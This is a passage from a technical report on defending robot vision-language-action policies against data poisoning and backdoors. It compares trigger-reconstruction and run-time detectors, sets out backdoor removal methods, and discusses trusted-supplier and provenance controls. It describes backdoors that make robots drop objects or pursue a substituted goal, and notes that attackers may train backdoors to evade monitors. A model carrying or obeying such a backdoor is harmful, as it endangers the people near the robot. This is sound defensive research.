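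Real robots also have steady errors. Takanami and colleagues had to correct faulty joint sensors on individual robots because the errors made trained policies drift slowly. An auditor would therefore need to compare each episode with others from the same robot, since a faulty sensor should affect most of them, while poisoning should affect only a few. If an operator actually performed the deviation, the commands would match the movement, but the video would show the robot going off course.

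## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a trained policy

A poisoned episode that passes the dataset audit affects the policy's weights, and a policy from an outside publisher may come without any training data to audit. In either case, a developer can examine the trained policy before deployment or monitor it while the robot works. Inspection before deployment has worked well on small models and on backdoors with one fixed output, but few VLA backdoors have one fixed output. Run-time monitors have caught most triggered runs in experiments, but against an attack that gives the robot a new goal, the best monitor also raised an alarm in about one in twelve harmless runs.

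### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, an early defense for image classifiers, works backward from the payload. For each label the classifier can give, software looks for the smallest change that produces that label whatever the picture shows. One way to write the search is

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x} \text{loss}\left(f\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p\big),\,y\right) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

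where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ is a clean picture and $y$ is the label under test. The mask $m$ selects which pixels to replace, $p$ is the pattern that replaces them, and the last term keeps the mask small. Making a classifier call every picture a stop sign normally takes a large change. If an attacker has trained it to do so whenever a small sticker is present, a small patch is enough. A label that needs a much smaller patch than the others is therefore suspicious, and the patch is a guess at the trigger.

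Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call this approach trigger inversion and judge it arguably the most successful in IARPA's TrojAI program. The program's testers trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The main score was the AUC, the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best trigger-inversion software scored just over 0.9 on image classifiers. The main alternative, looking for statistical anomalies in the weights, is fast because the software doesn't have to run the suspect model, but it was less accurate on large models than on small ones.

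TrojAI also covered small policies trained by reinforcement learning in simple simulated environments. In three such rounds, the detectors that testers selected for analysis had average AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. But some of those policies had layers of only 32 units, while a VLA has billions of parameters. The teams could also develop their detectors on labeled examples of clean and backdoored models, whereas a robot company usually has one suspect policy and no policy known to be clean to compare it with.

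Language models are closer to a VLA in size, and the results on them varied widely. In an April 2024 round with only 12 models, several teams separated clean and backdoored models perfectly. In October, no submission reached an AUC of 0.6. Each backdoor in the April round produced a fixed text, which one winning method, BAIT, exploited. If a model has been trained to produce a particular sentence, the sentence's first word makes the rest unusually predictable, so BAIT can try every word in the vocabulary as a possible start.

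Unreliable backdoors can be harder to find. The models in the April round responded to their triggers more than 95% of the time. When testers ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied, and the worst was no better than guessing. The drop in AUC was much smaller on question-answering models, with a median of less than 0.05. Many robot backdoors work only some of the time, so the result on language models is a concern.

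A developer may not recognize a trigger even after reconstructing it successfully. Reese and colleagues describe a competition on an image classifier with 16 planted triggers, in which 100 people tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. With one reconstruction method, 92% recognized a clownfish but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture. A robot developer who can't recognize the trigger can't search the demonstrations for it or keep it out of the workspace.

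### Why robot actions don't fit this search

Neural Cleanse needs a list of labels to try, which a robot policy doesn't have. OpenVLA divides each action dimension into 256 bins, so an action with seven dimensions has $256^7$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$, possible values. That is too many to try, and few would mean anything alone, because whether an action is right, such as moving the gripper 1 cm to the left, may depend on the situation at that moment.

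The payload also changes from moment to moment. To carry out a substituted task, the robot has to reach, grip, lift and release, and the correct movements depend on where the objects are. No single output appears in every triggered scene, so the search has no fixed target. A clean policy should also react strongly to small changes in the picture, because moving the soup can a few centimeters changes where the arm needs to go.

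A developer could search for a particular behavior instead, such as the gripper opening while it holds something. They would look for small changes to the scene or instruction that cause this behavior across many tasks. This might reveal a backdoor like DropVLA, which opens the gripper on cue, or one that sends the arm to a fixed position. The search would take much longer for GoBA, because the developer would have to run whole tasks to see which object the robot ends up moving.

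### Erasing the trigger from the image

A run-time defense monitors the policy's internal activity and responds when it becomes unusual, so nobody has to guess the trigger in advance. Three recent defenses use the policy's own harmless runs as the reference for normal activity, so they don't need a golden policy.

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) based a defense called BERA on how attention shifts toward a trigger. In the policies they studied, attention in the early layers was similar with and without the trigger, but in the later layers it moved from the task's objects to the trigger.

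BERA starts by dividing the camera image into patches. The model represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. From a sample of successful clean runs, the software estimates the average token $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how the numbers normally vary together. Each new token $b_j$ then gets the score

$$s_j = (b_j-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b_j-\mu)$$

This score extends the $z$ score from chip fingerprinting to many measurements at once. The software selects the high-scoring patches that also receive unusual attention in the middle and later layers. It blanks them out, and a separate network redraws them using the rest of the image. The policy then acts on the redrawn image, which no longer contains the trigger.

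Li and colleagues tested BERA on real robots with two backdoored VLAs and four tasks, running each combination 30 times. The attacker's chosen unsafe movement occurred in 90% to 97% of triggered runs without a defense and in 3% to 13% with BERA. BERA reduced success on ordinary tasks by at most one run in 30. Preventing the unsafe movement was easier than getting the robot to finish its task. With BERA, one of the VLAs completed its task in an average of 74% of runs with the trigger, compared with 86% without it. With the next-best defense, it completed its task in 34% of triggered runs.

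The main tests used a printed pattern that filled a tenth of the view, which is easier to spot than a trigger that belongs in the scene. When the trigger was a bottle cap, the attack succeeded more often. Each demonstration paired one image, taken before the arm moved, with a whole sequence of arm positions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a trigger that appears halfway through a task.

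### Testing which part of the image matters

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, who include several of BERA's developers, add a test of whether the suspicious region is really responsible. Their defense first calculates an uncertainty score for each image patch at each layer:

$$u = \frac{V}{E+2V}, \qquad E = \sum_{k=1}^{V} e^{z_k}$$

The model's vocabulary has $V$ entries, and $z_k$ is how strongly the patch's token favors entry $k$. The uncertainty score is close to 0.5 when the token favors no entry and falls toward zero as the total evidence $E$ grows. In clean runs, uncertainty differs from patch to patch because some patches show the task's objects and others show background. When Fu and colleagues triggered the BadVLA and INFUSE backdoors, uncertainty became nearly uniform across the image in the later layers and varied more than usual in the first layers. The software combines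 such signs into one risk score and uses clean runs to set the threshold for an alarm.

After an alarm, TrustVLA searches the image for a compact region that may have caused it. It picks out patches that gain attention in the later layers, groups them into regions of at most 16 of the image's 256 patches, and covers each region in turn. If covering a region brings the risk score back to normal, the software treats that region as the likely trigger and fills it in from its surroundings. If no region passes, the robot is supposed to stop. Backdoored policies completed 88% of triggered runs with the full method, compared with 74% when it used attention alone, without the covering test.

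In simulation, the undefended policies failed every triggered run. With TrustVLA, the BadVLA policies succeeded in 84% to 98% of triggered runs and the INFUSE policies in 87% to 97%, depending on the group of tasks. The monitor missed 11 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. On a real arm with a BadVLA backdoor, TrustVLA raised the number of successful triggered runs from 1 to 15 out of 30 on one task and from 1 to 24 out of 30 on another. Without the trigger, the same policy succeeded 17 and 28 times, respectively.

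Fu and colleagues also retrained BadVLA with a penalty for the internal changes that their monitor detects. The monitor still detected all 100 triggered runs, 50 at each of two penalty strengths. This was a limited test, on one group of tasks, of what an attacker who knew the defense might do. The method also assumes that the trigger is confined to a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues don't claim to recover from a trigger word, a tint over the whole image or a trigger that is part of an object the task needs.

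### Learning what is normal inside the policy

The detector in *TMT* uses two networks that learn from harmless runs. One learns to reproduce the tokens that enter the policy's backbone, with the average token from the previous look at the scene as context. If it reproduces the current tokens badly, the input is unusual. The other learns how tokens normally change between one layer and the next. For token $i$, its error is

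$$e_i = \frac{1}{d}\left\lVert g(H_l)_i - \frac{(H_{l+1}-H_l)_i}{\sigma_l}\right\rVert^2$$

where $H_l$ is the set of tokens at layer $l$, $g(H_l)$ is the predicted change, $\sigma_l$ is the usual size of the change at that layer, and $d$ is the length of a token. The software averages the largest errors, since a trigger may affect only a few tokens. An alarm sounds if either network's score passes its threshold. TMT only detects the trigger and makes no attempt to repair the image.

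During normal monitoring, the layer-change check covers only one pair of layers. The software chooses that pair after the input check flags a run on a familiar task, provided the layer-change errors in that run are also abnormal. It picks the pair where those errors stand out most. The results for TMT on unfamiliar tasks therefore apply to a robot that has already encountered a trigger on a familiar task and flagged it.

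### The comparison on unfamiliar tasks

The TMT paper compares its detector with ten others, not including BERA, on three attacks. Every detector was fitted on harmless runs from three of LIBERO's ten Long tasks and tested on the other seven, using backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

One of the other detectors compared was STRIP, which was developed for classifiers. It overlays other images on the input and measures how much the prediction varies. Predictions vary for a normal image but tend to stay the same when the image contains a strong trigger. The table also includes three detectors of general anomalies or failures. In each cell, the first figure is the share of triggered runs in which the detector raised an alarm, and the second is the false rejection rate.

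| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| STRIP | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4.0% | 15.1% / 0.3% | 22.8% / 0% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.7% | 5.1% / 1.1% | 26.0% / 0% |
| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |

TrustVLA did as well on BadVLA as in its developers' own tests. On GoBA, it raised alarms in 18% of triggered runs and 51% of harmless ones, so an alarm was evidence that the trigger was absent. STRIP usually rated triggered GoBA runs as more suspicious than harmless ones (AUC 0.94), but the threshold set on three tasks was much too high for the other seven.

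TMT's lead over other methods is tentative because its developers ran the comparison, adapted those methods to VLAs themselves, and describe the analysis as post hoc, so they may have made some choices after seeing results. On unfamiliar tasks, nearly all of TMT's detections depended on the layer-change check. Without it, TMT caught 0.6% of GoBA runs instead of 83.4%. A robot that met its first trigger during an unfamiliar task would be protected only by the weak input check.

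Most of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar tasks. When the developers fitted the detectors on harmless runs from all the tasks, TMT caught 95.4% of GoBA runs with a false rejection rate of 0.6%, and STRIP caught 80.4% with a false rejection rate of 3%. FIPER caught every DropVLA run with a false rejection rate of 6.9%. A factory robot that repeats a few tasks is therefore much easier to monitor than a household robot that gets new instructions every day.

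TMT gave similar results on other policies. On unfamiliar tasks, it caught 87.7% of GoBA runs with π0.5 and 83.3% with VLA-Adapter, with false rejection rates below 1%. On a real arm, it caught every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. RND, a general anomaly detector that uses only the robot's joint data, did equally well on the real arm. The attack may have moved the arm in ways that were easy to recognize, so this test is weak evidence about which detector is better.

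### Why a coherent wrong goal is hard to detect

BadVLA works by disrupting the policy's internal representation of the scene, and a monitor can detect the disruption without knowing the robot's task. GoBA depends on an intact representation, because the robot has to find the trigger object, grip it and carry it somewhere. Each movement would be normal if the robot had been told to move that object, and is malicious only because it was told to move something else.

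The detectors in the table measure how unusual a run is, and none directly compares the robot's apparent goal with its instruction. A run can be unusual because a backdoor was triggered or because the task is unfamiliar. In both cases, the robot moves competently toward a goal that was absent from the detector's training runs.

On GoBA, Deep SVDD raised alarms in 42.86% of triggered runs and the same share of harmless ones. That is three sevenths, so the detector probably flagged every run of three of the seven tasks and no run of the other four, whether or not the trigger was present.

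DropVLA is hard to detect for another reason. The robot still pursues the right goal, and the payload is a single action that also occurs in every normal task. The monitor has to detect either the gripper opening at the wrong time or the trigger's brief effect inside the model.

A separate vision-language model, similar to the judge that Altaweel and colleagues use for written plans, could check the goal directly by comparing the object in the gripper with the one named in the instruction. This check might catch GoBA once the robot had picked up the wrong object, but it would sometimes be wrong, and it wouldn't work for instructions that don't name an object.

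### Most alarms would be false

A detector's usefulness depends on how often triggers occur. If a share $b$ of all runs is triggered, the detector catches a share $c$ of them, and its false rejection rate is $f$, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c+(1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose one run in 1,000 is triggered. With TMT's figures for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks,

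$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.834}{0.001 \times 0.834 + 0.999 \times 0.086} \approx 0.0096$$

so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. In 100,000 runs, the detector would catch 83 of the 100 triggered ones and raise about 8,600 false alarms. A robot that did 200 runs a day would stop for no reason about 17 times a day and meet a trigger about once every five days. Triggers would probably be much rarer than that in practice, and the share of real alarms would fall almost in proportion.

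The same calculation gives about 1 real alarm in 7 for BadVLA and no false alarms for DropVLA. But the percentages suggest that the DropVLA test had only about 250 harmless runs. Even with no alarms in 250 runs, the actual false rejection rate could be as high as 1.2%, and at that rate only about 1 alarm in 17 would be real.

The false rejection rate would have to fall to about one in 1,200 harmless runs for half of the GoBA alarms to be real. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 harmless runs without an alarm. A company with a fleet of robots could collect those runs during normal work if it could be sure that none contained a trigger.

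Alarms might repeat because an attacker has left a trigger on the table all day, but false alarms can cluster too, so repeated alarms aren't necessarily stronger evidence of a backdoor. TMT's false rejection rate of 8.6% is consistent with 30 alarms in 350 harmless runs, and all 30 could have come from one task. A developer who found such a pattern could record harmless runs of that task and refit the detector. With harmless runs from every task, TMT's results for GoBA imply that about 1 alarm in 7 would be real.

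### What the robot should do after an alarm

Stopping the robot after an alarm can be unsafe or disrupt work. An arm that goes limp may drop what it is holding, so a stopped arm should usually hold its position and keep its grip. An attacker who wants to halt production can also exploit this response with a trigger that reliably sets off the alarm. Because most alarms are false, the system should pause the robot and show a person the scene, the instruction and the object in the gripper. The person should be able to spot a mistake as obvious as GoBA's at a glance.

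Automatic repair keeps the robot working, but it can also hide hazards from the policy. BERA and TrustVLA both paint over part of the camera image, and if they cover the wrong part, they could erase an obstacle or someone's hand. The policy would then plan its movement as if the space were empty. Fu and colleagues found no false alarms when they added harmless patches to 40 runs of one simulated task, but neither team tested its method with people near the robot. A robot that uses such a repair should run its collision checks on the original images.

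Detection delay matters as much as the detection rate for some payloads. TMT's developers measured delay in policy queries, in each of which the policy observes the scene and produces a new action chunk. Among detected runs, the average delay after the trigger appeared was zero queries for BadVLA, 0.3 for GoBA and 5.7 for DropVLA. A GoBA robot has to reach for an object and carry it away, so an operator who gets an alarm within a query or so can stop it early in that motion. DropVLA needs only one action to open the gripper, so an alarm several queries later would usually come after the robot had dropped the knife or glass it was holding, though it could prevent a second attempt.

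Long action chunks make delays worse, because the robot may finish the current chunk before the next check. A developer can reduce this risk by running the check on each new chunk before the robot executes any of it. Many robots have time for this with TrustVLA, which adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to a policy call of about 105 milliseconds in clean runs and up to 50 milliseconds on average in triggered runs. STRIP was too slow for the real arm in TMT's tests because it runs the policy on many altered copies of each image.

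However the robot responds to the alarm, it should save the images, instruction, joint positions and actions from before and after. An investigator could use this data to trace the behavior back to particular demonstrations. The images may also be the developer's only pictures of the trigger, and the best removal method so far requires such pictures.

### Removing the backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean data removes some backdoors and leaves others almost intact, so researchers have also tried deleting the parts of the model that carry them. Fine-pruning deletes units that do little on clean inputs, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. When Fu and colleagues applied it to VLAs with INFUSE backdoors, success on clean Spatial tasks fell from 97.6% to zero in 500 runs. On Object tasks it fell to 43%, and the robot still failed every triggered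 run. They presented these results as diagnostics for a rival method, and a gentler setting might have done less harm.

A developer who has a clean copy of the base model can instead undo the largest changes to its weights. Fu and colleagues reset the 20% of the model's components that had changed most from the base. The BadVLA backdoor was almost unaffected, and its trigger still removed 99.9% of the policy's normal success. For INFUSE, that figure fell to 60.1% on average. The repaired INFUSE policy succeeded in 77% of triggered runs on Spatial tasks but only 1% on Goal tasks. The size of a weight change is evidently a poor guide to where the backdoor is.

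The best results come from a method in *TMT* called self-distillation, which trains the policy to ignore a known trigger. The developers ran two copies of each simulated scene, one with the trigger and one without. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy looked at the clean scene and chose the actions, and the simulator carried out those actions in both. A second copy then learned to give the same actions for either view, by minimizing

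$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde o,\ell)-\pi(o,\ell)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the frozen policy, $\pi_\psi$ is the copy being trained, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $o$ and $\tilde o$ are the views without and with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behavior, and the second replaces the payload with normal behavior. This requires no separate clean policy, because a backdoored policy already behaves correctly when the trigger is absent.

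| Attack | Success without trigger, before | Success without trigger, after | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 91.8% | 0% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 94.6% | 0.4% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.5% |

These results are preliminary and come from simulation. The method also needs observations that contain the trigger, which a developer who only vaguely suspects a backdoor can't produce. After an incident, saved images might let the developer identify the trigger and record new scenes with and without it. The published tests don't show whether a policy trained to ignore one trigger would also ignore a larger or differently placed version, or a second trigger from the same attacker.

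Training against the wrong version of a trigger could even make the backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe experiments in which backdoored language models underwent adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behavior. In some cases the models learned to recognize their real triggers more precisely, so the backdoor remained but showed up less often in tests. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

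Replacing a backdoored policy is often more reliable than repairing it. If the developer has traced the backdoor to particular fine-tuning episodes, it can discard the policy, delete all data from the contributor of those episodes, and fine-tune the base model again. With a few hundred demonstrations, this takes far less compute than pretraining. If the backdoor came with the base model, the developer needs a base model from another publisher, whose training data may be just as hard to check.

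## Trusted foundry programs and what supplier accreditation achieved

A buyer who can't fully inspect a product can vet the people who make it. The US Department of Defense has done this for custom chips since 2004, first through a single trusted factory and later by accrediting dozens of suppliers. The program secured a supply of older kinds of chips but lost access to the newest ones, and no public evidence shows whether it has prevented tampering.

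### From one factory to 83 suppliers

In 1990 the National Security Agency (NSA) opened its own chip factory, which National Semiconductor ran. Glum (2024), in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics*, writes that the factory closed because it became obsolete and cost too much to run and upgrade without commercial customers.

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called for a strategy to secure trustworthy chips for weapons, intelligence and communications (Blessing 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The Defense Department and the NSA started the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other organizations' designs. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the government needed. One contract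 guaranteed access to IBM's factory, and another paid for security.

Around 2006, an agency called the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) began accrediting other companies. Accreditation let them compete for government work but didn't guarantee orders. By August 2014 there were 64 accredited suppliers, but industry officials told Mak's office that customers made little use of suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others lacked IBM's technology.

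IBM then left the business, transferring its chip operations to GlobalFoundries in 2015. Coleman (2023) reports in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, the findings of a 27-member expert panel, that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them over. The government of the United Arab Emirates owned GlobalFoundries' main investor, so US regulators required a board of approved American citizens to oversee the company's US operations. Mak found that the department had planned for tampering and leaks but not for the loss of its only advanced supplier.

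The NSA handed its share of the program to DMEA in 2016. In 2018, GlobalFoundries decided not to develop chips more advanced than the 12-nanometer generation, so the program could no longer guarantee access to the most advanced ones.

### What an accredited supplier must do

DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* bases trust in a chip on an assessment of the people and processes behind it. Accredited suppliers must prevent tampering, protect designs from reverse engineering, guard against interruptions in supply and maintain a chain of custody. Accreditation includes security clearances for buildings and staff, and DMEA reviews it every year. According to Glum, the program has accepted only companies owned and operating in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand.

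*Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2023), a presentation from the defense industry association NDIA, describes chain of custody as paperwork on how a supplier acquires, handles, transfers and disposes of materials and parts. Suppliers also log people and materials and keep sensitive work in sight.

A design company produces the layout for a custom chip, and a mask maker turns the layout into patterned plates that the foundry uses to print circuits onto silicon wafers. Other companies may cut up the wafers, package the chips and test them. DMEA accredits suppliers for each of these jobs, as well as brokers who can arrange the whole sequence.

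If an investigator later found a tampered chip, they could use the records to see who had access to its batch. A gap in the records would be a reason for suspicion even if the chips passed their tests. But the investigator couldn't tell from a complete log whether an authorized engineer had done honest work.

### A rule with many exceptions

The main rule, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*, is the Defense Department's Instruction 5200.44. The current version (2024) requires custom chips in the military's important systems to come from accredited suppliers. If none is available, the head of the military department or agency that needs the chip must weigh the risks and approve another source.

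The requirement doesn't cover ordinary commercial chips, which Coleman's panel says make up the vast majority of chips in defense systems. Blessing writes that the department has often waived the requirement even for custom chips, to save money or time. One participant in a workshop described in *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components* (National Academies, 2016) called lax enforcement by government program offices one of the biggest problems. NDIA points out that the instruction binds the department and not its contractors, so each program office has to write the requirement into its contracts.

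DMEA's 83 accredited suppliers, including 16 foundries, offered 193 accredited services in September 2023. That month, GlobalFoundries won a new ten-year, $3.1 billion contract for chips at 12 nanometers and larger. For newer chips, the Defense Department awarded Intel $3 billion in 2024 under the Secure Enclave program. Blessing warns that the department is still unprepared for Intel to change its plans for commercial reasons, as GlobalFoundries did.

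### Criticisms and replies

Accredited suppliers lagged behind the most advanced factories, which by 2024, according to Glum, were making 7-nanometer chips and preparing for 3 and 2. This gap had already delayed a new military GPS receiver, because no accredited supplier could make a chip it needed. Officials refused to waive the accreditation requirement, so the project team had to design its own safeguards and get them approved. Coleman's panel found that gaining access to the technology took more than two years. Glum replies that the program still supplies the kinds of chips the department uses most. Weapons also stay in service for decades, so a supply of old designs is valuable.

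**Cost and small orders.** NDIA puts government demand at about 2% of the world chip market, and its earlier report, *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group* (2017), put the department's share below 1%. A commercial factory has little reason to change its procedures for such a small customer. The program partly solves this by putting several customers' designs on one wafer and paying for guaranteed access. Coleman's panel heard estimates from $200 million to $5 billion for the cost of protecting classified work in a commercial factory, and considered none credible without more analysis.

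The panel wrote that it is reasonable to assume, "but impossible to prove," that staff with security clearances haven't tampered with a chip. It found that the program mainly protects secrets. To prevent tampering, the program relies on the factory's normal controls, but it doesn't verify that they work. Glum defends vetting suppliers in advance, arguing that checking every part afterwards could delay a weapon by years. The panel also saw value in the program's independent assessors, who work alongside suppliers.

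The panel rated how likely someone was to tamper with a chip at each stage. The overall risk also accounts for the harm that tampering would do, which the panel rated high at every stage.

| Stage | Likelihood of tampering | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | High |
| Checking the design | Medium | Medium to high |
| Making the masks | Low | Low to medium |
| Making the wafers | Low | Low to medium |
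| Packaging | High | High |
| Testing | High | High |
| Configuration and programming | High | High |

The department had concentrated on masks and wafers, which the panel thought needed the least additional protection. DMEA also accredits suppliers for design, packaging and testing, so the panel's criticism is mainly about where the department put its effort.

These ratings are expert judgments, and the low ones for manufacturing are open to dispute. The panel thought it would be extremely difficult to alter a chip in a modern factory without detection. Yet Yang and colleagues built the A2 trojan with so little extra circuitry that ordinary tests and power measurements would probably miss it. They didn't test whether a factory worker could get such a change past the factory's own controls, which the panel was relying on.

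### Checking data instead of people

In 2020 the department began moving toward "quantifiable assurance", which looks for signs of tampering in records that designers and factories already keep. For example, if a batch waits unexpectedly long between two steps, someone may have had time to alter it. Machine settings that differ from those used for similar batches could also be a sign of tampering, and extra chips could mean that someone is copying the design. Coleman's panel supported the approach but objected to the name, because reviewers can't measure security itself, only evaluate evidence of it.

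The department tested the idea in a pilot with the defense contractors BAE and Raytheon, which designed three chips for Intel and GlobalFoundries to make. Work began in November 2021, and the factories finished in May 2023. The companies were already collecting all the requested data except the country of origin. Reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities, but they were still evaluating the manufacturing data when the panel reported in August 2023. The pilot mainly tested whether companies could supply useful data and didn't establish how often the checks would catch a trojan.

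Getting the data was a major obstacle. Some makers of design software required confidentiality agreements before reviewers could see the software's output. In the GPS project, licensing problems kept important circuit blocks out of the design files, which limited how far reviewers could rebuild the design and verify it independently.

Officials have also called the change a move to "zero trust," which usually means that the buyer trusts no supplier automatically and checks everyone's work. The department's inspector general used the term in 2020 when announcing a review of the transition. The resulting report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022), found that the department had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for new security standards. The NSA had also declined to help lead the work because it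 couldn't expand its capacity in time.

The Department of Defense has since combined the two approaches. Its *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) allows the department's agencies to use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance or other risk-based methods that the agency's head approves. Evidence-based assurance justifies confidence in a chip with data such as test results and information about its security features. A supplier's accreditation counts as part of that evidence.

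In August 2026 the NSA published new guidance on custom chips. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the guidance covers 18 categories of threat and includes the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance. According to the chip company Rambus, the guidance keeps the accreditation requirement but calls for extra checks unless accredited suppliers do all the work.

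### Splitting the work between factories

Split manufacturing limits what any one foundry knows about a chip. One foundry forms the transistors, and another finishes the chip by adding wiring. Without the complete wiring, the first foundry has a harder time working out what the circuit does and where a trojan would be useful. Speakers at the National Academies workshop said that splitting the work earlier improves security because the first foundry learns less. IARPA had a program on the technique, and an Air Force center was considering it as a replacement for the trusted foundry. The department's 2025 instruction doesn't list split manufacturing among the approved routes.

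A robot developer can't easily divide a demonstration this way, because the operator has to see the task to perform it. But the developer can have someone else write the instruction after watching the recording. If an operator moved a box when told to move the soup, an honest labeler would write "move the box," and the episode would become a normal demonstration of another task. Relabeling could prevent an attack like GoBA, which depends on the mismatch between instruction and movement. It wouldn't stop an attack like DropVLA, where the instruction can be correct and only the timing of one action is wrong.

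### Did accreditation prevent tampering?

Glum writes that in over 15 years, no known malicious parts have come from accredited suppliers. This would be stronger evidence if the public knew how many of these suppliers' chips inspectors had examined, and how thoroughly. If ten designs contained trojans, inspectors who examined a random 5% of all designs and recognized half the trojans they saw would have about a 78% chance of finding none.

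There is also no good comparison group, because confirmed trojans are scarce among chips from all sources. Finding none from accredited suppliers therefore doesn't show that accreditation prevented them. Accreditation may have pushed attackers toward easier targets among ordinary commercial chips, but the public record doesn't show that either.

### Lessons for robot data

Accreditation is easiest to justify for critical uses. Coleman's panel recommended different levels of protection for different systems, since a nuclear weapon and an office computer don't need equally secure chips. A robot developer could require accredited data for a policy that hands tools to people or works in a hospital, and accept hobbyists' recordings for a policy that sorts blocks in a laboratory. The requirement would also have to cover the base model, because a backdoor like INFUSE can survive fine-tuning on accredited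 recordings.

Protection should also cover every stage. If the stages fail independently and stage $i$ has probability $p_i$ of compromise, the chance of at least one compromise is

$$P = 1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

If recording, storage, conversion, relabeling, mixing and fine-tuning each have a 2% chance of compromise, the chance that at least one is compromised is 11.4%. Making the recording stage perfectly safe lowers it only to 9.6%. Real stages won't be equally risky, so a developer should secure the weakest first. A collection site with guards and cameras may need less extra spending than an unreviewed script that rewrites every instruction.

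Commercial and community sources are likely to outgrow any pool of accredited data. The number of accredited chip suppliers rose from 64 to 83 in nine years, yet the program fell behind the newest technology. Robot data is growing much faster, with Hugging Face's collection increasing more than twentyfold in a year. A developer who insists on accredited data for everything may end up with a weaker policy or a long list of waivers. The developer would do better to decide early how to test and limit outside data, and to have a second collection company ready in case the first closes or changes its business.

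Custody records need to be combined with testing because they can help show that nobody changed a recording after the operator made it, but not that the operator was honest. Checks on the instructions, movements and trained policy provide separate evidence. An auditor also can't check a conversion without the raw recordings, a problem similar to the GPS project's missing circuit blocks. Contracts should give the developer those recordings, along with the conversion software and the original labels, before the work begins.

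Developers can also estimate how often their audits catch poisoned data, rather than rely on a record of "no known" attacks. A separate team could add harmless test episodes that imitate poisoning, without telling the auditors which ones they are, and remove them before training. If the auditors found 60 of 100, the developer would have a rough detection rate for that kind of attack. The rate wouldn't apply to attacks the team hadn't thought to imitate, but it would make a clean audit more informative.

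### Where the comparison breaks down

A log can track a wafer because the wafer can be in only one place at a time, but a dataset can have thousands of copies, and someone can alter one without leaving any physical sign. Guarding the developer's copy doesn't protect a customer who downloads another copy from a compromised account. Data is easier to check in one respect, though, because a hash can compare two copies exactly without damaging either.

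LeRobot also has thousands of contributors, compared with DMEA's 83 accredited suppliers, and clearances and annual reviews would cost more than most contributors' recordings are worth. Accreditation is more promising for commercial collection, because a developer who orders months of demonstrations may be one of the collection company's largest customers. That developer could demand inspections and records that the Defense Department, as a small customer, struggles to get from a chip factory.

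Chip buyers want every copy of a design to behave identically, but robot developers need variety in their recordings. A few accredited sites might have similar tables, camera positions and operating habits, and a policy could learn those habits as accidental triggers. Accreditation could therefore reduce the risk of sabotage while making accidental triggers more likely. Even several sites recording the same tasks would struggle to match the variety of several hundred hobbyists' homes.

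## Provenance records and supplier controls for robot data

A developer who wants recordings from several hundred homes can't accredit every contributor, but can record where each file came from and what happened to it afterwards. These records make later tampering easier to detect and help the developer find the affected robots when someone discovers a poisoned episode. They provide much weaker evidence that the person steering the robot was honest.

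### Signing at the recorder

Suppose an operator at a collection company records a robot putting soup in a basket. The recording software computes a hash of the files and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only this recorder should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, someone with access to the private key signed these exact files, and nobody has changed them since.

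A valid signature does not prove that the operator followed the instruction. People recorded GoBA's poisoned demonstrations by steering the robot normally, so a recorder would have signed them like any others. Signing would have been a bigger obstacle to Bühler and Schutera's attack, which edited clean episodes on a computer. The edited files would no longer match the original signature, so an attacker would need the recorder's key or would have to sign the files as a contributor.

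The signature has to cover the whole episode. Robot datasets often store the video in one file and the joint positions and actions in another. If the recorder signed only the video, someone could replace the actions and the signature would still be valid.

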